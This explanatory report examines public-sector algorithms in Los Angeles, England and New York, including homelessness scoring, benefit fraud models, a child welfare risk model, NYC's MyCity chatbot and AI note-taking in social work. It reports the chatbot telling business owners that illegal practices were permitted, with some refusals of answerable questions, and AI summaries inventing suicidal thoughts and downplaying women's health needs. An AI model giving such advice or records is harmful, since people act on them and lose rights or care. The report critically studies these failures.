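LAHSA changed how it used the old questions before it had the new ones. Under the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), a single adult needs a score of at least 8 or a recommendation from a case conference. The person must normally also have identity papers and proof of a social security number on file. Matchers then give priority to those who have been homeless or enrolled in a programme longest. For a new building with 50 flats, they alert 100 eligible people, and applications are handled in the order they arrive.

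This greatly reduces the damage a biased score can do, because someone with 9 points no longer waits behind everyone with 17. A biased score still matters for people just below 8. The race to apply also brings back some of the first come, first served approach that the VI-SPDAT's makers wanted to end. That approach favours people with a phone, papers and an attentive case manager.

The new questionnaire, now called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, came into use around the spring of 2025. Los Angeles County's *Black People Experiencing Homelessness (BPEH) Recommendation Tracker* (2025) describes a plan to train more than 1,000 staff and to review the tool's first six months that September. The county was still running training sessions in April 2026, when its *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) described the tool as the replacement for the VI-SPDAT for adults.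 In September 2025, families and young people were still being assessed with the old questionnaires. The project started with single adults because they are the largest group, but The Markup had found much wider racial gaps among young people.

### Predicting who will lose their home

Los Angeles County also uses a predictive model to find people who are about to become homeless. The California Policy Lab at UCLA built the model, and the lab's executive director, Janey Rountree, also worked on the new questionnaire. The model looks for patterns in records from county services, such as hospitals, mental health care and benefits, rather than relying on what people tell a case manager. It produces a list of people at high risk, and county staff phone them and offer help.

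In Context's *Los Angeles uses AI to fight homelessness crisis*, Rountree said that $2,000 to $6,000 at the right moment can put a household back on track. A false positive therefore costs the county some money but does not expose anyone to an investigation. Contacting people is harder. Michigan Public (2023) reported that the county never reached half the people on its lists, because people in unstable situations often change their phone number and address. Some had already lost their homes by the time a case manager reached them, and no longer qualified.

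The programme had served more than 700 people since 2021, and 86% of them had kept their housing, according to CalMatters' *Los Angeles County Is Testing AI's Ability to Prevent Homelessness*. Most people at risk of homelessness never become homeless, so many of them would have kept their housing without the programme. It kept six more people housed for every 100 it served if 80% of similar people would have kept their homes without help, or 26 more if 60% would have. People who answer the phone and accept help may also be better organised than those the county could not reach, so comparing them with everyone else on the list could be misleading.

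A University of Notre Dame study in Santa Clara County, also in California, found that people at risk of homelessness who got financial assistance were 81% less likely to become homeless within six months than those who didn't. This is good evidence that the payments help, but it doesn't show that the Los Angeles model picks the right people to receive them.

### Housing benefit checks in England

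Housing benefit helps tenants on low incomes pay their rent. English councils run it under national rules, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) covers most of the cost. Councils used to ask every claimant for much the same evidence. In late 2011 the department told them they could vary the checks according to risk, an approach known as risk-based verification.

Companies including Xantura and TransUnion sold councils software that rated each new claim as low, medium or high risk. A low-rated claimant might only have to prove their identity, while a high-rated one could be asked for original documents or visited at home. The department expected about 55% of claims to be low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. Under typical council policies, an officer who disagreed with a rating could raise it but not lower it. The department told councils not to publish the details, in case fraudsters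 learned how to avoid a high rating. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, estimated in *Poverty Panopticon* (2021) that councils had scored more than 540,000 applicants.

Councils could at least stop using a system they had bought. The Guardian reported in 2019 that North Tyneside had dropped TransUnion's system after it wrongly rated low-risk claims as high-risk and delayed people's payments. A year later the newspaper found that around 20 councils had stopped using such ratings.

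The department later built its own model to flag likely fraud and error in existing housing benefit claims. Council staff review the claims it flags. In June 2024 the Guardian published official figures, released under freedom of information law, on the first three years. About two-thirds of the flagged claims were correct, which meant that more than 200,000 people had been reviewed unnecessarily. Reviewing the correct claims cost about £4.4 million, or roughly £22 each. That excludes the time tenants spent finding payslips and bank statements, and the worry the reviews caused. The department said it could not comment because of the coming general election.

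The model did much worse than the department's pilot had suggested. Still, a third of flags leading to a correction is not obviously a bad result, because most claimants are honest, as they were in Rotterdam. To judge the model, the department would need to compare its flags with reviews of similar claims chosen at random, and count both the money recovered and the money spent.

### What an authority can correct

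The quickest correction in Los Angeles was to change the rules for using the score. LAHSA could lower the threshold and add other criteria with a policy document, while the new questions took more than six years to go from the committee's recommendation to daily use. English councils could also change how they used the ratings they bought. They set the evidence required for each rating in their own policies, within the department's guidance, so they could require less evidence from people with a high rating without changing the software.

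A council can also test a risk rating without knowing how it was designed. For example, it could fully check 200 claims rated low-risk and 200 rated high-risk, chosen at random within each group. If it found errors in 20 of the low-risk claims and 24 of the high-risk ones, the rating would hardly be worth paying for. In Los Angeles, The Markup could also recalculate the scores from people's answers, because the questionnaire was on paper and its points were public. Its totals matched the official score 98.9% of the time. A council cannot do this when the supplier keeps its formula secret.

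Councils have less control over the DWP's list. They can't change the model or its cut-off, and they have no contract to end. But their staff carry out the reviews, so they know which flags were wrong and what kind of household each one concerned. A single council may have too few cases to show a pattern, but fifty councils that pooled their results could probably tell the DWP which tenants its model wrongly flags most often. Each council can also write clearer letters and give tenants more time to reply before it suspends a payment.

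Sharing a system with another public body can be as frustrating as buying one. After The Markup's investigation, the Los Angeles city council voted unanimously to ask LAHSA to produce a plan by April 2023 for reforming the scoring. By February 2024, LAHSA had reduced the weight of the score but had not delivered the plan, according to The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024). In a July 2025 motion, two members of the Los Angeles City Council (2025) complained that LAHSA controlled all the relevant data and that the city had no direct influence over who got the homes it funded and built. They argued that flats stood empty while people with high scores waited for paperwork and people with lower scores who were ready to move in did not qualify.

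The motion asked LAHSA to explain how the new tool differed from the old one. The Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) records that a committee approved the motion that December. By then, staff had been using the new tool for about nine months.

Control of the Los Angeles system is now moving from LAHSA to the county, for reasons that have little to do with the scores. In June 2026 HUD announced that it was suspending all funding to LAHSA and the regional system it led. The suspension put 7,545 households at risk of losing housing or services, according to LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026). LAHSA, which local leaders also accused of mismanagement, gave up its federal roles in September, according to Schrank's *LA regional homeless authority bows out of federal roles* (2026). In October a judge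 kept the suspension on hold while key roles moved to the county, and in November the judge planned to approve a settlement with a timetable for the change, according to LA Local's *Here's how LA's federal homelessness funding is changing* (2026). The county will presumably take over the questionnaires along with HUD's requirement to rank people by vulnerability.

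## New York City's disclosure laws and its business chatbot

New York City's council can pass laws that bind city agencies, whereas the Los Angeles city council could only ask another agency to change its scoring. New York's council has passed three rounds of laws on algorithms since 2017. The first created a task force, the second required a yearly report, and the third created an oversight office. Meanwhile, the city was using a model that picks child welfare cases for extra review, and later a chatbot that advised business owners.

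### A task force without a list

In August 2017, James Vacca, who chaired the council's technology committee, proposed that agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing, and let the public test those algorithms. Vacca had been unable to answer residents who asked about the results of such systems. City officials objected that the plan would be hard to carry out, create security risks and help people game the systems.

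*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history of the episode from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, describes how the bill became narrower. A later draft required a public list of every system and its purpose instead of the code. The final version dropped the list too and only set up a task force to make recommendations. The council passed it by 47 votes to 0, and it became law in January 2018.

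Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force that May. Its 20 volunteers came from city agencies, universities and advocacy groups, and they had 18 months to recommend how the city should oversee automated decisions. Members wanted to see some real systems first, but two of them told the council in April 2019 that the city had not identified any, despite numerous requests. In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019) said that officials cited privacy and security, and had made the members abandon a form they were designing to collect basic facts about each system. The members had no legal power to demand information, and the law did not require the city to disclose anything proprietary. At the same hearing, the task force's chair, a senior official in the mayor's administration, said the city did not plan to produce a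 list of systems for the members or the public.

The task force spent months on what counted as an automated decision system. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that helps someone make a decision, which could include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Members never agreed on a better definition. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) says in its final report that it eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The child welfare agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), had a seat on the task force. ACS had started using its risk model in the month the mayor appointed the members, but the model was not among the four examples.

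The definition was a problem, but it was a poor reason to show members so little. The city could have started with a dozen systems that everyone agreed were covered and debated later whether spreadsheets counted.

### Yearly reports and a critical audit

De Blasio created the post of algorithms officer when the task force reported in November 2019, and agencies began to disclose some of their tools. Local Law 35 of 2022 made yearly reports a legal requirement. By 31 March each year, the city must tell the mayor and the council which algorithmic tools each agency used in the previous year. Agencies may withhold information if disclosure would break the law, endanger the public or interfere with an investigation, according to the text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

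A tool counts only if it uses AI or a similar method of data analysis, it makes decisions or helps staff make them, and those decisions materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools from 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools from 11 agencies for 2022. The other 39 participating agencies, including the buildings and housing departments, reported none. The increase could come from wider use, better reporting or both, because the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools.

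The law also depends on somebody reading the reports. At a hearing in March 2024, Jennifer Gutiérrez, by then chair of the technology committee, asked the city's technology chief to share the 2023 report. He promised to find it, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Can the 2023 report on AI use across city government* (2024).

In February 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, who audits state and local government, published an audit of how ACS and three other city agencies used AI. It found that agencies had to report some of their AI but that there were "no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI", as Vice quotes it. ACS was using the model, which it had built itself, to choose abuse and neglect cases for quality review. The agency had disclosed the model, but no citywide rule covered how to test it or what results would be unacceptable.

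DiNapoli's follow-up audit came out on 27 August 2026. It found that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations, and still had no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city also had no complete inventory and no formal process for handling the public's concerns, and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The city responded that its latest list included a record number of tools.

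### Choosing families for extra review

ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates the probability that the agency will confirm physical or sexual abuse of each child within the next 24 months. The highest probability for any child in the case determines the case's score, much as in Allegheny County. The unit reviews the cases with the highest scores.

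Reporters used a public records request to get the agency's internal technical audit. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) gives a much fuller picture of the model than the city's own list does:

| | City's public entry, March 2026 | Documents and replies The Markup obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | ACS records of past and current child welfare involvement | 279 variables, including neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, a caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls about a child |
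| Training data | Closed investigations, 2012 to 2022 | Cases from 2013 and 2014 |
| What a review can lead to | Staff correct gaps in documentation or practice | More interviews with the family and others, referrals to services, consultations with the agency's lawyers |
| Accuracy | No figure | Individual predictions "more likely to be incorrect than correct" |

ACS retrained the model in 2025, which explains the different training data. It may also have changed the inputs, but the current entry doesn't show whether a family's address still affects its score. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* says the earlier inputs also included the state of the home, the family's "financial resource management" and whether a parent was abused as a child.

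The internal audit found that the training data probably contained "implicit and systemic biases", because the agency investigates some families disproportionately often, and that location could partly stand in for race. It also found that the model predicted harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child being under one year old. Because severe harm is rare, the model is wrong about most of the families it flags.

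ACS does not tell parents, their lawyers or caseworkers when the model flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said her office had never seen any sign of such a tool in the documents it receives in those cases. Karlena Hamblin, who grew up in foster care, had been under the agency's watch since she was three months pregnant, and she will probably never learn whether the model played a part in her case.

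Hiding the score from staff is reasonable because a high number could influence how they judge the family. That reason doesn't justify hiding it from a parent's lawyer once the case is in court. ACS argues that the model needs no public oversight because it only sets priorities for human reviewers. But those reviewers can order more questioning of a family, which is a burden even if the agency takes no further action.

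ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes the outcome of a case, including whether a child is removed, and says an experiment to test this isn't feasible. That is hard to accept, because comparing cases just above and below the cut-off for review over several years would give a reasonable answer without denying a review to anyone who would otherwise get one. The unit reviews 200 to 300 cases a month, so in a month with room for 250, it reviews the case ranked 250th but not the one ranked 251st, although their risks are almost identical.

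ACS had therefore found the main weaknesses itself, but the public learned of them from reporters seven years after the model launched. The agency and the mayor could change or stop the model at any time, with no supplier to consult. The council could pass a law requiring ACS to notify families, while the State Comptroller could only make recommendations.

### The business chatbot

In September 2023 the city added a chatbot to MyCity, its website for public services, so that business owners could ask which rules applied to them. A contractor, Nuvalence, helped develop the chatbot, which ran on a language model the city bought through Microsoft's cloud platform. The commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, knew that an Air Canada chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about a refund, which led to a lawsuit. He told a panel that government must not "lose that kind of trust even one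 time", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

The Markup and the local newsroom THE CITY tested the chatbot and published their results in March 2024. The chatbot's answers suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, federal subsidies that help low-income people pay rent. According to its answers, employers could also take a cut of workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage.

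Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems and left the chatbot online. The city improved some answers, seems to have restricted the questions the chatbot would take, and warned users not to treat its responses as legal advice. The warning did little to solve the problem, since the chatbot's purpose was to tell business owners what the law required. Stoyanovich, the former task force member, called the decision to keep it running "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*. A year later, the city expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

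The City Comptroller, an elected official who audits city agencies and is separate from the State Comptroller, examined MyCity next. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 2025) describes a test in which auditors asked the chatbot about business waste. It replied that it only knew about city government topics, but gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. In one set of 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered, it failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was. The failures in the audit are mostly refusals and inconsistencies, so the restrictions may have made the chatbot safer but less useful.

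The auditors and the technology office also disagreed about how to count errors. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of the ratings were negative. The office divided the negative ratings by all the responses, which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied, and got about 2%. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, because people who ask about a law often can't tell whether the answer is right.

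The office claimed an accuracy above 95%. When the auditors calculated accuracy as a share of all questions asked, they got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. At roughly 1,100 questions a month, about 80 to 170 would not get an accurate answer. None of these percentages distinguishes a harmless refusal from advice to break housing law. The auditors recommended structured tests designed to make the chatbot fail. The office replied that it already ran such tests, but gave the auditors only a one-page summary of one from 2023. It disagreed with all seven of their recommendations about MyCity.

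The chatbot ended under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. A member of his transition team had seen the reporters' work and suggested that cutting the chatbot might save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 Mamdani called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. Its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000 to build, but the running costs were unclear. If half a million was the yearly cost, each question cost the city almost $40. MyCity as a whole had cost more than $100 million.

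The chatbot was offline by 4 February, about 22 months after the reporters' first story. Adams or his technology office could have switched it off at any time during those months, because the information it drew on was still available on the city's websites. The City Comptroller could document the faults but not order the office to act. The council could question officials and had power over budgets and laws, but the chatbot was still online when Adams, who had launched it, left office.

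### Why the reporting law suits a score better

A family doesn't know that a model has scored it, so its lawyer can learn this from a public list of the city's AI tools. Such a list is less useful to people who use a chatbot, because they already know it exists and need to know how often it is wrong and on which topics.

The law's second test also fits a chatbot badly. If a landlord turns away a tenant because of the chatbot's advice, the landlord, not the city, has made the decision, and the person harmed may never have used the chatbot. In October 2024 the technology office distinguished "algorithmic tools" from AI applications in testimony to the council, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools* (2024). The boundary seems to have become less strict in practice since then, because Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026), an overview based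 on the yearly disclosures, includes generative chatbots.

Even a complete entry would reveal little about the MyCity chatbot. Describing it as a tool that answers questions about running a business would be accurate but wouldn't help a shop owner. An agency can list the inputs to a risk score and explain what staff do with the result, but a chatbot accepts any question and may answer the same one differently the next time. The city also may not know what data the underlying model was trained on.

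Yearly reporting is also too slow. The first report that could have covered the chatbot was due on 31 March 2024, six months after it launched and within days of the reporters' story. By then the city was already changing the chatbot's warnings and answers.

However, a public chatbot is much easier for outsiders to test. Reporters found its errors within months by typing in questions, but they needed internal documents to learn the inputs to the child welfare model. A law for chatbots could therefore require an agency to test its chatbot after every major change, publish the results, and take the chatbot offline if it gives illegal advice.

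### The third attempt

The council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of AI bills, in November 2025. It creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability that will analyse agencies' tools, consider public comments and carry out "corrective action", according to the New York City Council (2025). The office must also publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before agencies start using them. These powers would fill the largest gaps in the earlier laws, which gave nobody outside an agency the job of testing or fixing its systems.

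The administration was supposed to create the office by June 2026. City & State reported in late August that the budget included six posts but that the city had announced nothing further. Six people would have to cover 86 reported tools, plus any that agencies have failed to declare. Meanwhile, the council has moved on to more AI bills, which EPIC, a privacy organisation, says it discussed at a council-wide hearing in October. Opening the office would probably do more good than passing more bills.

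In the New York City Council's *City Council Establishes New AI Oversight Office* (2025), Gutiérrez, who sponsored the bill, describes the office as independent. But the mayor's administration has to set it up, and the office's staff may find it hard to stop a system the mayor has publicly promoted, as Adams did with the chatbot.

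## AI note-taking in social work in England and Scotland

The AI tools that write up social workers' visits are harder to check than New York's business chatbot, which anyone could test by typing in a question, because each record describes a conversation that only a few people heard. The records also matter long after the visit. Managers use them to decide how much care to provide, courts may rely on them, and people who grew up in care often ask to read theirs as adults.

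Councils want the tools because paperwork takes up so much of the job. Social workers spend only about 20% of their week face to face with the people they support, according to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article on a study of the same name by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker is an associate director. Dumfries and Galloway Council, in south-west Scotland, found that its children and families staff worked nine hours a week more than it paid them for. It could not afford more administrators. Stephen Morgan, who runs the council's social work services, described what it did instead at a February 2026 webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* (CELCIS is a centre for children's care at the University of Strathclyde.)

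### How a visit becomes a record

Two of the main tools are Beam's Magic Notes and Microsoft's Copilot. The social worker typically records the visit on a phone. A speech recognition model turns the recording into a transcript, and a language model summarises the transcript. A template sets the headings, so the same conversation can become a case note, a list of actions or a draft assessment. The social worker then edits the text and, in Dumfries and Galloway, copies it into the council's case system by hand.

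Errors can enter at every stage. Suppose an older woman says, "I can't get in the bath on my own since the fall. My daughter used to help."

| Stage | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The phone picks up her words | Her daughter talks over her |
| Transcript | "I can't get in the bath" | "I can get in the bath" |
| Summary | She has not been able to bathe alone since her fall | She has some mobility problems |
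| Draft assessment | Needs help with washing and has none | Washes with her daughter's help |

Any of these errors could cost her the help she needs, and none would look odd to a manager who wasn't there.

Oliver Bruff, a researcher on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, told the webinar that hospital wards and large families talking at once produce poor recordings, and that the tools can do worse with unfamiliar accents, speech impediments and people whose first language isn't English. The later stages depend heavily on the template. Morgan's template for general meetings includes talk about the weather and the football in the notes, while the one for formal supervision leaves it out. The template is one of the few parts of the product that a council can shape, and his council sensibly gave Beam 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes to work from.

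Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist, and told the webinar that the council's data protection assessment treats it as a new way to gather the same data. That is fair for the transcript, but generating a document from a conversation also involves choosing what to leave out, which a typist doesn't do. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* lists transcription and generated documentation as separate uses of AI. Councils should assess them separately too, because an assessment that covers only transcription will miss the risk that a generated document leaves out something important or gives it the wrong emphasis.

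### How councils buy the tools, and what they cost

Eighty-five local authorities used one AI transcription tool in 2025, according to Parker. Councils often run short pilots and sometimes shorten their procurement process. In Dumfries and Galloway, Morgan saw a demonstration of Magic Notes, an AI note-taking tool, invited the heads of ICT and procurement to see one, and started a pilot in the adult protection team. The council has since given compulsory training to 1,100 staff. Using the tool is optional, and about 300 of them use it regularly.

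Other councils use Copilot, and the established suppliers of social care software are developing their own tools, so some councils may get AI note-taking through an upgrade. Parker also warns of "shadow use", in which staff use general-purpose products that can transcribe. Specialist suppliers may offer to run a pilot and evaluation with each council, which is less likely with a general tool.

Checking the notes probably costs a council more than the licence. Microsoft launched Copilot for businesses in 2023 at $30 per user per month. Suppose a council pays £25 a month for each user and £30 for an hour of a social worker's time. The licence pays for itself if it saves 50 minutes a month. But if the social worker spends ten minutes checking each of 40 notes, the checking takes nearly seven hours and costs £200, so a business case that leaves it out will greatly overstate the savings.

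### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers from 17 authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025 for a study it published in February 2026, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on adult social care. Most of the social workers had used the tools, and they were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent on documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one social worker could see four times as many people a month and another had stopped working at weekends. Some neurodivergent and disabled staff found the job much more manageable with the tools. Several people said they listened better when they weren't taking notes.

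These accounts fit what Morgan reported from the Dumfries and Galloway pilot, where staff saved up to nine hours a week on average. The team had many vacancies, so it may have had more paperwork to catch up on than most teams. The council planned to repeat its study of how staff spend their time once the tool had been in full use for a year, which should give a better estimate.

The same enthusiastic social workers had seen serious errors. One AI-generated record mentioned suicidal thoughts although the person had "at no point" talked about them. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage. Others found wrong names, gibberish, and a conversation about a cat in a child's file. One described the language her tool used about children as "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

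Social workers disagreed about how much checking was enough. Some went through the AI-generated text line by line and saved no time. Others skimmed it for two minutes and pasted it into the system. Bruff said nobody admitted to leaving AI errors in their own records, but several had seen them in colleagues' work, which suggests that some overestimate how well they check.

The interviews can't show how common the errors are, and the councils' own evaluations rarely help because most measured hours saved or assessments completed. One manager wanted to know whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A few councils with more resources looked at the quality of records or involved people who had been in care, but the researchers found almost no systematic evidence on whether decisions became better or fairer.

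The same problem affects the larger claims. *How Microsoft AI Can Save 225,000 Social Care Hours Annually* (Potter, 2026) reports that Lancashire County Council's use of Microsoft's AI across social care saves 225,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of 140 full-time staff. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show whether the records are accurate.

### Who is responsible for the record

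Suppliers and councils both respond to the risk of errors by saying that a social worker reviews and approves every record. Social workers largely accept this because their professional code already makes them responsible for what they write. The institute warns that they could face professional or legal consequences for mistakes the AI introduced.

Placing all the responsibility on social workers is unfair and a poor way to prevent errors. A social worker can correct one record, but only the council can find out the tool's error rate, compare it with another product or make the supplier fix it. The council also has its own legal duty to keep personal data accurate, whatever it asks staff to sign. Parker adds that councils should reserve some of the time the tool saves for checking its output. If managers fill all of that time with extra visits, the two-minute skim will become normal.

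Rules on when to use the tools vary just as much. Some authorities ban them from statutory assessments, safeguarding (protecting people from abuse or neglect) and decisions about whether someone has the mental capacity to choose for themselves. Morgan, however, chose an adult protection team for the first pilot partly because its work was statutory and complex. Some police forces don't allow AI transcription in joint meetings about a child. In healthcare, Bruff said, the tools fall under medical device rules, and NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* promises templates for hazard logs and safety cases. A social worker, a nurse and a police officer in the same meeting can therefore be following different rules.

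Most people have agreed to let social workers record them. In Dumfries and Galloway, parents and carers sometimes refused, but children did not. Morgan thought children might agree because of the imbalance of power, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are comfortable being recorded. Other people had bad memories of recorded police interviews, and some social workers would not record anyone with paranoia.

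### The London School of Economics experiment

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) describes an experiment by a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE) that tested whether language models summarise the same needs differently for women and men. Such differences are much harder to see than an invented suicidal thought, which the person who made the visit can notice.

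Rickman's study used real written assessments of older people from one London authority, dating from 2010 to 2020. Like the reporters who tested Rotterdam's fraud model, Rickman compared versions that differed only in gender. A language model made the second version of each text, changing "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example. The final set of 617 pairs excluded texts that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, because swapping the gender would have changed their meaning.

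Four models then summarised every text: BART and T5, both from 2019, and Llama 3 and Gemma, both from 2024. Each did so with six different length limits, which gave

617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries,

or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), the university's press release, mistakenly gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

Google's Gemma showed the largest differences, and Meta's Llama 3 showed none that were statistically significant:

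| Number of uses | Summaries about women | Summaries about men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms, Gemma | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms, Gemma | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable", Gemma | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex", Gemma | 105 | 167 |
| Physical health terms, Llama 3 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health terms, Llama 3 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

In one pair of Gemma's summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications". In another pair, one summary described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, while the other described a woman with otherwise identical details as independent despite her limitations.

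The wording of an AI summary could affect who gets care. In England, an adult's eligibility depends partly on being unable to achieve at least two outcomes from a list set out in law, such as washing or preparing food. A summary that replaces "unable to" with "needs some assistance with" weakens the case for help, though a good assessor should still ask what the person can do.

Most of the differences came from omission. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a term not in the original, so the models rarely invented diagnoses. But Gemma dropped or softened women's health problems more often than men's.

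The experiment is strong evidence about these four models but much weaker evidence about the tools councils use. LSE points out that it is unclear which models those tools run on. The experiment also used texts of at most 500 words, written by people, so it did not include the further errors that recording or transcription could introduce. Nobody seems to have shown that a biased summary changed anyone's care.

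Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. That is a reason to test the newer version, but nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on care records with newer models. Related studies suggest that newer or larger models won't necessarily solve the problem. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examined how openly available models summarise people's life stories, found that larger models did not necessarily have fewer problems with race and gender, and that models often gave too little weight to emotionally important events. In one test of inclusivity on a different task, reported in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a significant gender difference, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout did not. Councils therefore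 need test results for the particular model in their tool, and new results whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Why reading the summary is a weak check

Public support for these tools depends on human review. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) examines attitudes to them in social care. In an experiment that Meers presented at the webinar, carers in England read about a fictional care assessment. In some versions a social worker took notes by hand, in others a social worker checked an AI tool's summary, and in others the tool was used with no mention of a check. Ratings were sharply lower on almost every question when no check was mentioned. When the summary was checked, carers rated the AI version as more transparent than handwritten notes, but worse for privacy and for treating someone as a person.

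When social workers check an AI-generated summary by reading it, false statements are easier to notice than omissions. To spot an omission, they have to remember what the person said, perhaps after three more visits, and the summary itself may influence what they remember. The summary also reads just as smoothly when the recording was unclear, whereas rough handwritten notes often show where the writer was unsure.

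Bias is almost impossible to find by checking records one at a time. Gemma's summaries contained on average 3.9 physical health terms for a woman and 4.1 for a man, but a social worker checking a woman's summary doesn't see what the model would have written about an identical man. Each record could pass a careful check even if the whole set was skewed. Similarly, screeners in Allegheny County corrected individual risk scores without recognising the general fault.

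In Dumfries and Galloway, managers check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-generated. This should catch clumsy language, but without the recording, a manager who wasn't at the visit can't tell whether the record is accurate.

### A sampling audit

A council can measure errors by comparing a small random sample of records with the recordings. Suppose staff produce 6,000 AI-drafted records a quarter. The audit could work like this:

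1. Each week, someone picks eight records at random, which makes about 100 a quarter, and saves the recording, the transcript and the tool's first draft.
2. An experienced social worker from another team listens to the recording and lists the facts that could affect a decision, before seeing the record.
3. The auditor compares that list with the first draft and with the final record, and notes anything serious that is missing, invented or changed.
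4. A second auditor repeats ten of the cases, to see whether the two agree on what counts as serious.

The weekly selection matters because recordings and transcripts are kept only briefly. Dumfries and Galloway has Beam delete them after at most 90 days, and staff can ask for earlier deletion. This protects privacy but also destroys the evidence an auditor needs. The council should tell people that it keeps a few recordings longer for auditing, and limit who can hear them.

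If 15 of the 100 first drafts contain a serious error and six of the final records still do, the social workers corrected nine of the 15, or 60%. The council then has a rough measure of how well its human review works, as well as its software. With six errors in 100 final records, the true rate is probably between 2% and 13%, or 120 to 780 records a quarter. That estimate is imprecise but much more useful than none. If the auditors found no serious errors in the final records, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

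The council should decide beforehand what result would make it act, which Rotterdam seems not to have done with its fraud model. For example, if more than five in 100 final records contain a serious error, it might stop using the tool for statutory assessments until it has found the cause. It should also record about 50 visits that social workers write up themselves, with the consent of the person being visited, and audit those write-ups in the same way, just as Amsterdam tested its caseworkers as well as its model. Parker acknowledges that the tools may produce records at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes.

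Auditing the 100 AI-drafted records at 90 minutes a case would take 150 hours a quarter. If Dumfries and Galloway's 300 regular users each saved one hour a week, the audit would use about 4% of the time saved.

A sample of 100 is too small to compare groups of people. To reliably detect the difference between a 10% error rate for one group and a 5% rate for another, the auditors would need about 435 records from each. Councils that use the same tool could pool their results. To check for gender differences, it is easier to copy Rickman's method and run gender-swapped versions of the same notes through the tool. Rickman has published the code and about 400 artificial case notes, so a council could ask its supplier to run this test before signing a contract, without handing over anyone's file.

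### Minute and Local Transcribe

Central government has been building its own alternative, a transcription and summary tool called Minute. It comes from i.AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Tests in central government suggested that Minute saved an hour of administration per meeting, and 25 councils were due to try it, according to Government Transformation's *Local Councils trial 'Humphrey' AI tool for the first time*. The trial eventually involved 400 users in 22 authorities, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, and i.AI published the code.

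All 22 councils answered a questionnaire for the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. The Association wrote the questions with i.AI and the housing ministry, MHCLG. A questionnaire is a reasonable way to learn what councils thought of Minute and what obstacles they met, but finding out how often the summaries were wrong requires comparing them with the recordings.

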